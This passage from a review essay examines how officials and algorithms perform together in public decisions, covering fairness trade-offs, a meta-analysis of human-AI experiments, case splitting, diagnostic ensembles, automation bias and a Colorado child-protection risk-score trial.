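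Combining people and algorithms can also produce more equal results than either alone. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, examined 58,765 vacancies at Denmark's largest job portal. The algorithm's candidate lists were the least balanced by gender. Recruiters searching alone produced more balanced lists, and recruiters who looked at the algorithm's suggestions before searching produced the most balanced ones. However, recruiters chose for each vacancy whether to look at the suggestions, so the vacancies where they did may have differed in other ways. Commercial recruiters also have different aims from public offices.

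### Why hiding a trait from the algorithm can backfire

Agencies often remove race or gender from an algorithm's inputs to make its results more equal. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows why this can fail when the person making the final decision knows the trait.

Suppose an official is estimating how likely people are to miss repayments. She believes the rate is 15 percent in group A and 35 percent in group B, but records show 22 and 28. An algorithm that ignores group membership gives her the overall average, 25 percent. That matches the average of her own estimates, so she keeps both estimates and the 20-point gap between them. If an algorithm instead gives her each group's recorded rate, she has reason to revise them. If she weights the records and her beliefs equally, her new estimates are 18.5 and 31.5 percent, and the gap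 falls to 13 points.

| Algorithm's output | Gap if the algorithm decides | Gap if the official decides with its help |
|---|---|---|
| One average for everyone | 0 points | 20 points |
| A separate rate for each group | 6 points | 13 points |

Removing the trait makes the algorithm's own decisions more equal and the official's less equal. In general, the gap in her decisions is

w × (true gap) + (1 − w) × (gap she believed in)

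Here w is the weight she gives the records. In the simplest version of the model, w = nτ² ÷ (nτ² + 2σ²), where n is the number of past cases, τ² measures how unsure she is of her beliefs and σ² measures how much outcomes vary within a group. The gap shrinks when there are more past cases or when she is less sure of her beliefs. If she were certain of them, w would be zero and the separate rates would not help.

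Gillis and colleagues asked 1,241 people recruited online to guess how others had scored on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of comparable test-takers. Some participants, chosen at random, saw an average for men and women together, while others saw an average for the test-taker's own gender. Women had scored higher overall, but participants who saw the joint averages rated them below men, after the results were weighted to match the mix of people who took the test. The difference disappeared among participants who saw separate averages.

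The evidence is weaker for comparisons between men and women of the same age and education, which is how the model defines a disparity. Participants given joint averages rated these men and women about equally. Separate averages made the guesses more accurate but widened the difference in women's favour. Gillis and colleagues think participants had misunderstood how education relates to performance for each gender, rather than simply marking women down. They called these results preliminary. In the summary of a later talk with the same title, Gillis (2025) says the experiment confirmed that leaving out protected traits can have unintended consequences for fairness.

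The argument concerns officials with mistaken beliefs. An official who dislikes a group may not change her decisions when she sees better figures. If the records reflect discrimination, separate rates would make an official more confident in a false difference between groups. Some laws also forbid using the trait at all.

Another approach is to warn the person about possible bias. Daish (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, had 48 non-experts make parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a visual display of possible ethnic bias. Decisions made with the display showed less ethnic and sex bias than decisions people made alone. But Daish had balanced the AI's recommendations beforehand, and adding the display made decisions only marginally fairer than the balanced advice did by itself. A real agency would first have to find a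 way to balance the advice.

### When there are too few places

If a housing service has 50 places, helping one applicant means turning away another. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways of sharing out such places. Strict ranking serves everyone in the top category before moving to the next, while weighted shares reserve a proportion of places for each category.

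Either method can create disparities between groups that its rules don't mention, because a group's chance depends on how its members are spread across the categories. Moon and Guha took shelter figures from a large North American city and supposed that families ranked above single adults for permanent housing. Refugees were more likely to be in families. With places for only 5 percent of people, 5.5 percent of refugees would get one, compared with 4.4 percent of other people. The gap is only about one percentage point, but refugees' chance would be 26 percent higher. Reserving 70 percent of places for families and 30 percent for single adults would cut this relative advantage to 13 percent.

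Scarcity also increases the effect of officials' choices, which Moon and Guha leave out of their model. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for 50 places, and the algorithm would give 25 to each group. If officials replace five people from group B with five from group A, A gets 30 places and B gets 20. Applicants from A then have a 3 percent chance of a place and those from B have a 2 percent chance, so A's applicants are 50 percent more likely to get one. With 1,000 places, the same five changes would also create a gap of one percentage point, but A's applicants would be only 2 percent more likely to get a place. An agency rationing a service should therefore report both the absolute gap and the relative one.

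With weighted shares, some families lose places to single adults who may need them less. A lottery would give everyone the same chance but ignore urgent need. In simulations of homelessness services, Pokharel (2025), in *Beyond Automation*, also found that repeated allocations could entrench inequalities between groups over time, even when each allocation appeared fair.

### Which measure suits which decision

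So far "fair" has mostly meant equal error rates, but a public office may have good reason to use another measure. Equal treatment at equal risk means that two people with the same estimated risk get the same decision, whatever group they belong to. Horizontal equity is the broader principle of treating like cases alike, and vertical equity means treating different cases differently when the differences justify it. Raaphorst, in *Sociological imagination to understand equity and equality in public service delivery*, observes that people associate officials' discretion with both the risk of unequal treatment and the potential for greater equity. An official who overrides the algorithm can promote vertical equity by responding to a real difference, such as a disability missing from the file, but inconsistent overrides violate horizontal equity.

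When groups differ in risk, treating people at the same risk equally usually conflicts with having equal error rates across groups. Suppose a judge has 100 defendants from each of two groups, and an accurate score puts everyone's chance of reoffending at either 20 or 60 percent. She detains everyone scored at 60 percent, which is 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second. Of the 60 people in the first group who would not reoffend, she detains 20, or 33 percent. Of the 72 in the second group who would not reoffend, she detains 8, or 11 percent. To equalise these rates, she would have to detain 20 low-risk people from the second group or release some high-risk people from the first.

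COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, became the best-known example of this conflict. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), the people COMPAS labelled high risk reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. But journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk twice as often as white defendants.

For decisions such as bail, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, generally favour treating people the same if they pose the same risk. They would even include gender in the score where necessary, because women reoffend less than men with similar criminal histories and a gender-neutral score overstates their risk. This is persuasive when the risk estimates are good. But if police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a score that predicts arrests will overstate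 that group's risk. A lender could also discriminate by using only neighbourhood default rates and ignoring each applicant's income. An official who looks at the applicant's income may then correct an unfairness that would remain if everyone with the same score were treated the same.

Equal error rates suit benefit claims better, particularly equal rates of refusing people who are entitled to payment. Entitlement is usually a fact about the present, which the agency can establish by asking for another document or making a visit. If it wrongly refuses more people in one group, it can investigate that group's claims more thoroughly without lowering the standard for anyone. A judge cannot check in this way what a defendant will do next month. For scarce housing, vertical equity is the natural starting point, because people in greater need should have a better chance of getting it.

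Vertical equity also matters in taxation, both in setting bills in Dakar and in choosing which returns to audit in the United States. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) used about 72,000 random audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to simulate different ways of selecting returns. The richest tenth were the most likely to understate their tax, and understated it by the most on average. A simple model resembling the IRS's traditional method recovered $6.1 billion a year, and 12.8 percent of its audits found no significant error. A more flexible model reduced that share to 3.5 percent, but it recovered only $3.1 billion and selected nobody from the top fifth of earners, because it looked for people likely to have made an error of more than $200, regardless of how much more.

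Forcing that model towards equal error rates across income groups cut revenue to $0.5 billion. Black and colleagues did better by predicting how much tax each person had understated. This moved audits towards high earners and raised revenue to $10.2 billion, though 23 percent of audits then found nothing. Almost every return the flexible model chose did contain an error, so an auditor reviewing its choices one by one would probably have approved nearly all of them, and would have had no reason to notice that the richest fifth were missing.

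## Controlled experiments, from the laboratory to civil servants

Experimenters choose cases whose answers they know and decide at random who sees a program's advice. They can therefore compare people, the program and the two together on the same cases, which an agency can rarely do with its own officials. On average, advice has made people in these experiments more accurate, but still less accurate than the person or the program alone, whichever was better.

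### What 106 experiments found

For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) started with 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, described 106 experiments with 370 separate results.

Some experimenters counted correct answers, while others measured the size of errors or the quality of a text. To put the results on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), with a slight correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points between the averages.

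| Humans with AI, compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where humans were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

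On average, then, the experiments produced augmentation without complementarity. If scores follow a bell curve, the average for people with AI was higher than about 74 percent of the scores of people without it, but lower than about 59 percent of the scores of the better partner working alone. The second comparison slightly understates how well people with AI did, because the better partner is chosen by its score, which may be high partly by luck. Any publication bias probably worked in the other direction, since Vaccaro and colleagues expect it would favour studies reporting a gain.

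Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended heavily on which partner was better alone. One team of researchers tested two tasks using the same screen, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. When they classified pictures of birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI.

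Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, has little chance of noticing which of the AI's answers are wrong. The hypothesis fits the clinical data of Campagner and colleagues, in which doctors and AI together did better than either alone only where the AI was slightly less accurate than the doctors.

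A public office has the strongest reason to buy a program when the program is more accurate than its staff. In those conditions, people with AI advice fell furthest below the AI alone, but they also improved most over people working unaided (g = +0.74). A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore be especially misleading, because it would show the improvement but not the shortfall against the AI alone.

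The losses were in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. Decision tasks made up about 85 percent of the results. Creation tasks, such as writing text or making an image, showed a small average gain, though with only 34 results it could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues think AI helps with creation tasks by filling in the routine parts. This suggests that AI may be more useful to a benefits office for drafting the letter that explains a decision than for advising on the decision.

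More than 95 percent of the systems used the advice design, so the average is weak evidence about other ways of dividing the work. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive (+0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, too wide to show whether dividing the work helped.

Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average. Agencies often hope that these additions will help officials catch mistakes. The experiments varied widely, so some may do so in particular settings. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98 percent of the variation in the comparison with the better partner reflected real differences between studies rather than chance.

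### Deciding which cases a person should see

These experiments predate today's language models, but the same pattern has appeared with newer models. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) recruited about 3,500 people online in 2024 to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and saw the right answer after each statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and had a chance of winning another $20. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated its estimates.

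Their analysis is based on a function V(x), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing x, the AI's estimate of the probability that the statement is true. Someone who simply followed the AI would be right with probability max(x, 1 − x). This is 80 percent when the estimate is 0.8, and also when it is 0.2, because the AI is then equally confident that the statement is false. A person adds something where V(x) is higher than max(x, 1 − x).

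| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Accuracy of following the AI | Accuracy of people who saw the estimate, V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People were more accurate than the AI when its estimate was uncertain, between about 33 and 69 percent, and less accurate when its estimate was outside that range. The best arrangement therefore gives the uncertain statements to a person and leaves the rest to the AI. This is case splitting, with the boundaries set by measuring how people use the AI's advice.

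An agency could use the same method to avoid testing every arrangement. If it tries one in which officials see all the estimates, and later learns which decisions were right, it can work out V(x) and use it to predict how other arrangements would perform. This assumes that an official's accuracy depends on the estimate she sees, not on the arrangement. Agarwal and colleagues tested this assumption by using results from 1,501 participants to predict how well five arrangements would work, then trying all five on new participants. Each prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result.

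| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People who see one of three levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| Case splitting, with no estimate shown | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Case splitting, with the estimate shown | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Seeing the AI's estimate made people more accurate, but they would have done better by copying it. Only case splitting beat the AI alone. It added 1.4 points when people didn't see the AI's estimates and 1.6 points when they did, a difference that could easily be chance. Nearly all the gain therefore came from choosing which statements to give to people. Case splitting without the AI's estimates also took a third of the time people needed to judge every statement themselves.

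People gained little from the advice on their own share of the statements because the AI was least informative about those. On the others, where the advice was useful, people under-responded to it, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment rather than averse to algorithms. When participants said that a statement was definitely false, it was true 29 percent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that accuracy would rise by 1.7 points if people gave their own evidence the weight it deserved, but by only 0.1 if they corrected the weight they gave to the AI.

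An earlier experiment found the reverse among professional radiologists, who judged their own evidence fairly well but gave too little weight to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. If so, experienced officials may need different training from newcomers.

Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40 percent less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated 50 percent likely to be true. This resembles the "asleep at the wheel" problem in the model of Athey and colleagues, but here it barely reduced the overall quality of people's own evidence, so hiding or blurring the AI's estimates to keep people alert would not have helped. In another experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that people relaxed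 so much with a better AI that they did worse than with a less precise one. An agency cannot assume that its own staff will behave like either group.

In this experiment, participants who saw advice simplified to one of three levels, roughly "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", were as accurate as those who saw exact estimates. Some of the risk scores that American courts use before trial similarly report risk in a few broad bands.

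In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model at the time, with web access. The model alone was right on 86.4 percent of a sample of the statements, but people who made the final decision after seeing its estimates would be right on only 83.0 percent. The best form of case splitting would send people 13.9 percent of the statements, down from 45.5 percent with GPT-4o, and its gain over the AI alone would fall from 2.3 points to 0.4.

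Even this may overstate what people could add. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's supposed errors by hand, they judged that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database. The calculation also assumes that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they had to GPT-4o's. Still, it shows that a better model can quickly remove the benefit of involving people when they have no private information and the AI can search the same web pages.

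### Combining separate judgments

In an ensemble, people judge each case without seeing the AI's advice, which avoids the problem of how they respond to it. Choudhary (2023), in *Human-AI Ensembles*, argues that this can help even when neither partner has a clear advantage and neither is accurate enough alone. Dividing a task by strengths is difficult in such cases.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested combinations of doctors and language models on 2,133 written descriptions of patients. Doctors using an online platform had already supplied 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most probable diagnoses for each description. They then combined the doctors' and models' answers by computer, giving more weight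 to sources that had been more accurate and to diagnoses ranked higher.

Suppose a doctor has a weight of 0.5 and a model has a weight of 0.7. The doctor lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while the model lists only the clot. Each weight is divided by the diagnosis's place on that list, and the results are added. Pneumonia gets 0.5 points and the clot gets 0.95 (0.5 ÷ 2 + 0.7), so the clot comes first in the combined answer.

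Four of the five models did better than the average doctor, and all five combined did better than 85 percent of doctors. Yet adding a single doctor to the combined models made the group more accurate. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual doctor listed it 30 to 38 percent of the time, usually first. Doctors missed the right diagnosis in 49 percent of cases, and in those cases the models listed it 31 to 51 percent of the time.

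The doctors helped because they made different mistakes. They had no private information, since everyone read the same text. For the Wikipedia statements in the fact-checking study, by contrast, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that even the best statistical rule for combining people's answers with the AI's would be right 75.3 percent of the time, hardly better than case splitting. The people in that calculation had already seen the AI's estimates, so their answers were not independent, but the type of question probably matters too. Two partners who are both wrong about a true-or-false statement always agree, whereas two who make unrelated mistakes will rarely choose the same wrong diagnosis from thousands, so agreement on a diagnosis is strong evidence that it is right.

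Many public decisions end in yes or no, but some of the questions behind them are open-ended. A caseworker may need to work out why a family's income has changed, or what kind of help would keep someone in his home. Ensembles may be better suited to these questions than to the final decision. An office would need a record of past answers to set the weights. Zöller and colleagues used a fifth of their cases for this and tested the rule on the rest.

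No patient received a diagnosis from these ensembles, and a doctor who saw the combined list might have overruled it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* also notes that the study covered diagnosis but not treatment. The models are old, and better ones may leave doctors fewer mistakes to correct.

The closest test in government concerns hiring. *How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making* (2025) compared how public managers and an AI assessed the profiles of 695 real job candidates who differed in gender and ethnicity. Combining the assessments appeared to reduce ethnic bias, though the paper describes this analysis as exploratory.

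Averaging a human's and an AI's scores can be fairer than relying on either alone only when their biases run in opposite directions, and even then it may not be. Suppose managers mark minority candidates down by 6 points and an AI marks them up by 2. The average leaves these candidates at a disadvantage of 2 points, which is smaller than the managers' bias but no smaller than the AI's. If the AI also marked them down by 2 points, the average would leave them 4 points behind, and the office would be fairer if it used the AI alone.

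The researchers also asked 538 public managers, each of whom made four decisions, how they would use advice. The managers gave equal weight to advice from an AI and from a person, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to introduce ensembles because it shows no general aversion to algorithms. When the researchers reminded them that discrimination in hiring is illegal, some of the results suggested that they gave the AI's advice more weight. Managers might therefore turn to an AI as protection against an accusation of discrimination without knowing whether it discriminates.

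### Risk scores, stereotypes and civil servants

The computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied public decisions more directly, in experiments with people recruited online. Participants read short profiles of criminal defendants or loan applicants and predicted how those people would behave, with or without a risk score. As in most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the score made people's predictions more accurate, but still less accurate than the score alone. Participants also could not judge how accurate they or the algorithm were. In the pretrial task, they responded to the score by raising their risk estimates more for Black defendants and lowering them more for white defendants.

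Green and Chen later asked 2,140 people to make decisions as well as predictions. Some participants decided whether to release defendants before trial, and others decided whether to approve government loans for home improvements. A good pretrial decision weighs the risk of releasing someone against the harm of detaining them, and a public lender may accept some risk to help people who need the money. Seeing a risk score changed how participants weighed risk against these other concerns. In the pretrial task, they became more sensitive to differences in risk, which slightly widened the racial gap in detention. In the lending task, they became more cautious and approved about 8 percent less aid.

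The scores had made people's predictions more accurate, so an evaluation that measured only accuracy would have counted both changes as improvements. A legislature that wants a loan programme to reach poorer households has already decided how much risk to accept. Showing officials a score could change how much risk they accept in practice, without a vote by the legislature.

Researchers in the Netherlands tested for automation bias and for selective adherence, the tendency to follow a machine's advice mainly when it agrees with existing beliefs, including stereotypes. In their first experiment, 605 people assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than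 the expert.

A second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background and gave the same result. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This was true whether they thought the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert, so replacing an expert with an algorithm would not have removed the bias.

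When the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, they again found no extra deference to the algorithm. Unlike the public, the civil servants also showed no selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm that led to discrimination. The researchers think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to the problem, so the result does not necessarily mean that officials are less prone to stereotypes. The experiment does not show how long such an effect lasts.

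The finding on automation bias is also limited. Comparing an algorithm with an expert shows whether people defer more to the algorithm, but both groups could have deferred too much. Other research on public decisions is mixed. In one experiment, people trusted algorithmic risk assessments more than those of experts, even after learning that the algorithm did no better than untrained people.

### Professionals overseeing a biased algorithm

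European law relies on human oversight to prevent AI systems from discriminating. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested this idea with people who make hiring and lending decisions for a living. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes as a test of work. They also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

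The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" version used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" version left out both traits, which lowered accuracy from about 91 to 85 percent for hiring and from 92 to 85 percent for lending. There were so few applicants that the researchers had no separate data to check these figures against.

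In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between 12 pairs of applicants. The researchers randomly assigned 460 to work alone, 474 to receive advice from the fair AI and 477 to receive advice from the generic one. Participants' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had worked or how much that applicant had repaid. The researchers warned those who used the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

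The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. Before choosing, Italians had tended to say they preferred Italian applicants, and Germans that they preferred Germans. Using an AI did not change how much these preferences affected the professionals' choices. As in the model of Gillis and colleagues, hiding a trait from an algorithm did not stop its users from acting on that trait.

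An early account by EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the Commission, reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". A year later, EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they followed the advice just as readily whether or not it came from an AI designed to be fair. These findings are compatible, since overseers can follow both kinds of advice at the same low rate. An official can fail as a safeguard both by accepting some biased recommendations and by rejecting some fair ones to follow her own preferences.

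The experiment gave participants a reason to accept the biased advice, because the generic AI appeared more accurate and they earned more by choosing better performers. Interviews and workshops with 13 of them suggested that fairness can also conflict with the company's interests at work. When it did, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A civil servant may face a similar conflict, even with no profits to protect, if her office rewards her for the number of cases she closes or the amount of fraud she finds.

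In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues found a larger effect in a résumé experiment with 528 people. Participants assessed candidates for 16 high- and low-status occupations, using simulated AI recommendations with different degrees of racial bias. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants favoured white candidates when the AI did. When the AI was severely biased, their choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations. Wilson concluded that people accepted the AI's biases unless those biases were obvious.

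The two experiments differ in who took part and how the advice was presented, so the gap between their results has no single explanation. But people did not reliably filter out biased recommendations in either experiment. One reason may be that each choice looks reasonable by itself, as in the tax audits that Black and colleagues simulated. Someone who hires a qualified man over a qualified woman has not necessarily discriminated, and a pattern of discrimination becomes clear only across many decisions.

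### What a short task leaves out

Experimenters need known answers, so they tend to choose questions such as whether a Wikipedia statement is true, or which diagnosis is right for a patient in a written case where experts have agreed on one. The question of whether to take a child from its parents has no such answer, so an experiment can more easily show that advice changes the decision than that advice improves it.

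A written profile also leaves out private information that an official might have. Participants usually see the same facts as the algorithm, or can at most search the web. Laboratory results may therefore underestimate what officials can add, but they do not measure how well officials would separate useful private information from noise.

Other features of experiments probably make human review look more effective than it is in practice. The participants who checked facts for Agarwal and colleagues learned the right answer within seconds, while a benefits officer may never learn that she refused a valid claim. Most of them also finished in less than an hour. An official may use the same program for years, with a queue of cases waiting, and her attention could fade after she has seen it be right hundreds of times. She might also learn its weaknesses, as the amateur chess players of 2005 did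 with their programs. A session of 30 or 40 questions is too short for either to happen.

Participants lose little by making mistakes. Someone who misclassifies a statement loses a 35-cent bonus, but a judge may be named in the newspapers if a defendant he released kills someone. Detaining someone needlessly doesn't bring that kind of publicity. Officials may therefore follow advice to detain more readily than advice to release, or follow the program whenever doing so protects them from blame. Experimenters can pay more for some correct answers than for others, but they can't easily reproduce the fear of a public inquiry.

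Managers, colleagues and office rules can also affect how officials use a program's advice. A supervisor may require a written reason for every override but none for following the program, which makes disagreement more work. Colleagues may warn one another that a score is unreliable for a certain kind of family. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the arrangements researchers choose to study may not represent those used in practice. Even a perfectly designed experiment with civil servants would measure how they respond to advice on one day, before their managers and colleagues have settled on how they expect them to use it.

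## Child protection workers with risk scores

Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year alleging child abuse or neglect. For each report, staff have only minutes to decide whether to send an investigator to the home. They know what the caller said and can look up the family's history, but they usually decide without meeting the child. A needless investigation is intrusive and can traumatize a family, but failing to investigate can leave a child in danger.

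Several counties now give staff a risk score to help with these decisions. Researchers have run three randomised trials of such scores, covering many months of work by real officials who have private information and face real consequences. In two of the trials, children fared better when staff could see the score. The third was too small and too disrupted to show whether they did.

### A trial in Colorado

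*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial that ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers met to go through new reports. Someone read the allegation aloud, and the team discussed it and had to agree on whether to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the team could also look up a risk score from 1 to 20 for each child. The analysis covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Families kept their original assignment if someone reported them again.

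The score reflected how likely the agency was to place the child in foster care within two years. That chance was under 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20. The algorithm used several hundred facts, but its predictive power came mostly from the household's past contact with child protection. It did not use race and had no information about the new allegation. Teams did not have to consult the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see one.

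Grimon and Mills then linked the children to statewide hospital records, which the algorithm's developers had not used. Among children whose scores were hidden from the team, there were 16.6 injury admissions per 100 children. Access to the score cut this rate by 3.4 admissions per 100 children, or 21 percent. The result is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068). If the score made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 percent of the time.

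Injuries were one of six signs of maltreatment that the researchers had chosen before the trial, along with others such as emergency admissions and exposure to drugs or alcohol. All six fell, and an index combining them fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), about 11 percent of the difference between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who did not. The share of children with the most extreme values fell from 1.5 to 0.6 percent. However, the researchers had not specified the index or the analysis of extreme values in advance. The evidence that children did better is fairly good, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

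The tool cost about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year after that. Grimon and Mills estimate that it saved the public $1.25 million, assuming it prevented the maltreatment of 20 children. Some of those children may already have been maltreated, so the true saving could be much lower. A quarter of the estimated saving would still have covered the initial cost.

### Why high scores did not lead to more investigations

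Teams in Colorado investigated about 30 percent of children whether or not they could see risk scores. With or without the scores, they investigated high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones, so the scores did not help in the obvious way, by sending investigators to the children who scored highest.

There are good reasons for this. Regardless of a family's history, the law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as a clear report of sexual abuse, and rules one out if the allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect. Investigators had also visited 30 percent of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, and a child at high risk may gain little from another visit.

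Teams with the score nevertheless chose better. Random assignment had made the two groups of children equally at risk. Among children the teams did not investigate, those in the group with scores later did better on the harm index by 0.06 standard deviations, which suggests that teams with the score were better at recognising who was safe. When these teams did investigate, they found an injury about 11 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for teams without the score.

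Grimon and Mills think the score spared teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what the new allegation meant given that history. A high score might prompt someone to ask what had changed since the last visit. In their notes, teams with access to scores were 4.3 percentage points more likely to use words about timing, such as "prior" and "new", and 4.1 points more likely to mention siblings or custody. These are small changes, and the second is only borderline significant. But the health benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes, and help with a family's history should matter most in those cases.

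The trial cannot rule out that a simple reminder to think about family history would have had some of the same effect. But for 11 percent of the children assigned to have scores, the team tried to look up a score and found it temporarily unavailable. Those children did no better than those whose scores were hidden.

The result can be reconciled with the model of Amin and colleagues, in which a person gains little from an AI whose evidence she already has. These workers could look up nearly everything the algorithm used, but a team with a few minutes for each report may not take in a long file, even if it is open on the screen. In the model, the gain depends on how much of the algorithm's evidence the team has already absorbed. The team also had the allegation, which the algorithm lacked.

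### Estimating a rule that nobody tried

These results show augmentation. To find out whether there was complementarity, Grimon and Mills also needed to know how the algorithm would have done alone. The law prevented them from testing this, so they estimated what would have happened under a rule of investigating the 30 percent of children with the highest scores.

Teams working without scores investigated about 30 percent of children at every score level. If a rule used the scores to pick 300 out of 1,000 children, these teams would investigate only about 90 of those 300.

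| | Rule would investigate | Rule would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | 90 children: outcome known | 210 children: assume they would have been no worse off without a visit |
| Team did not investigate | 210 children: assume a visit would have reduced harm by R | 490 children: outcome known |

Hospital records already show the outcome for the 580 children on whom the team and the rule agree, but the other 420 require assumptions. The assumption for the children in the top right favours the algorithm, because some of them probably benefited from a visit. Grimon and Mills tried many values of R for the children in the bottom left, without letting any child's harm fall below that of a child with no relevant hospital visits.

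Even with these assumptions in the rule's favor, children did slightly better with teams that could see the score than they would have under the rule, though the difference was never statistically significant. Outcomes were roughly equal only if a visit reduced harm by more than one standard deviation, about twice the difference between children who entered foster care and those who did not.

This is some of the strongest field evidence for complementarity in a public decision, but about two-fifths of it depends on outcomes that nobody observed. It also compares the teams with only one algorithm. A different algorithm that could read the allegation, or that predicted which children would benefit from a visit, might do better alone than the teams did.

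Grimon and Mills also asked whether teams should have deferred to the highest scores more often. Among children who scored 20 but were not investigated, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. Teams with the score had apparently already picked out most of the children in danger, so a rule requiring them to investigate every child who scored 20 would have added little.

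### Large racial differences among few children

When teams could not see the scores, they investigated Black children with below-median scores at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children with below-median scores. When they could see the scores, the rates were similar. However, only 170 of the children were Black, about 4 percent of the sample, and some groups in this comparison contained as few as 23 children. Siblings receive the same decision, and the average report named about two children, so 23 children may represent only about ten families. Across all Black children, investigations fell by an estimated 13 percentage points when teams could see the scores, with a wide margin of error.

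The score also appeared to narrow differences in harm between groups. Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children all had worse outcomes than other children when teams worked without the score, and access to it reduced these gaps by an estimated 50 to 80 percent. None of the reductions was statistically significant. An earlier draft reported a highly significant result for the four groups together, but Grimon and Mills later traced this to an error in how their software did the calculation. The data make it unlikely that the score widened the gaps by ethnicity, gender or income, but they don't rule out a wider gap for Black children.

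Relying on the algorithm alone is estimated to have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated without it, with no sign that the extra investigations would have made those children safer. Much of the protection against unequal treatment in Colorado therefore seems to have come from the teams' freedom to disagree with the score.

### Northampton, where supervisors did follow the score

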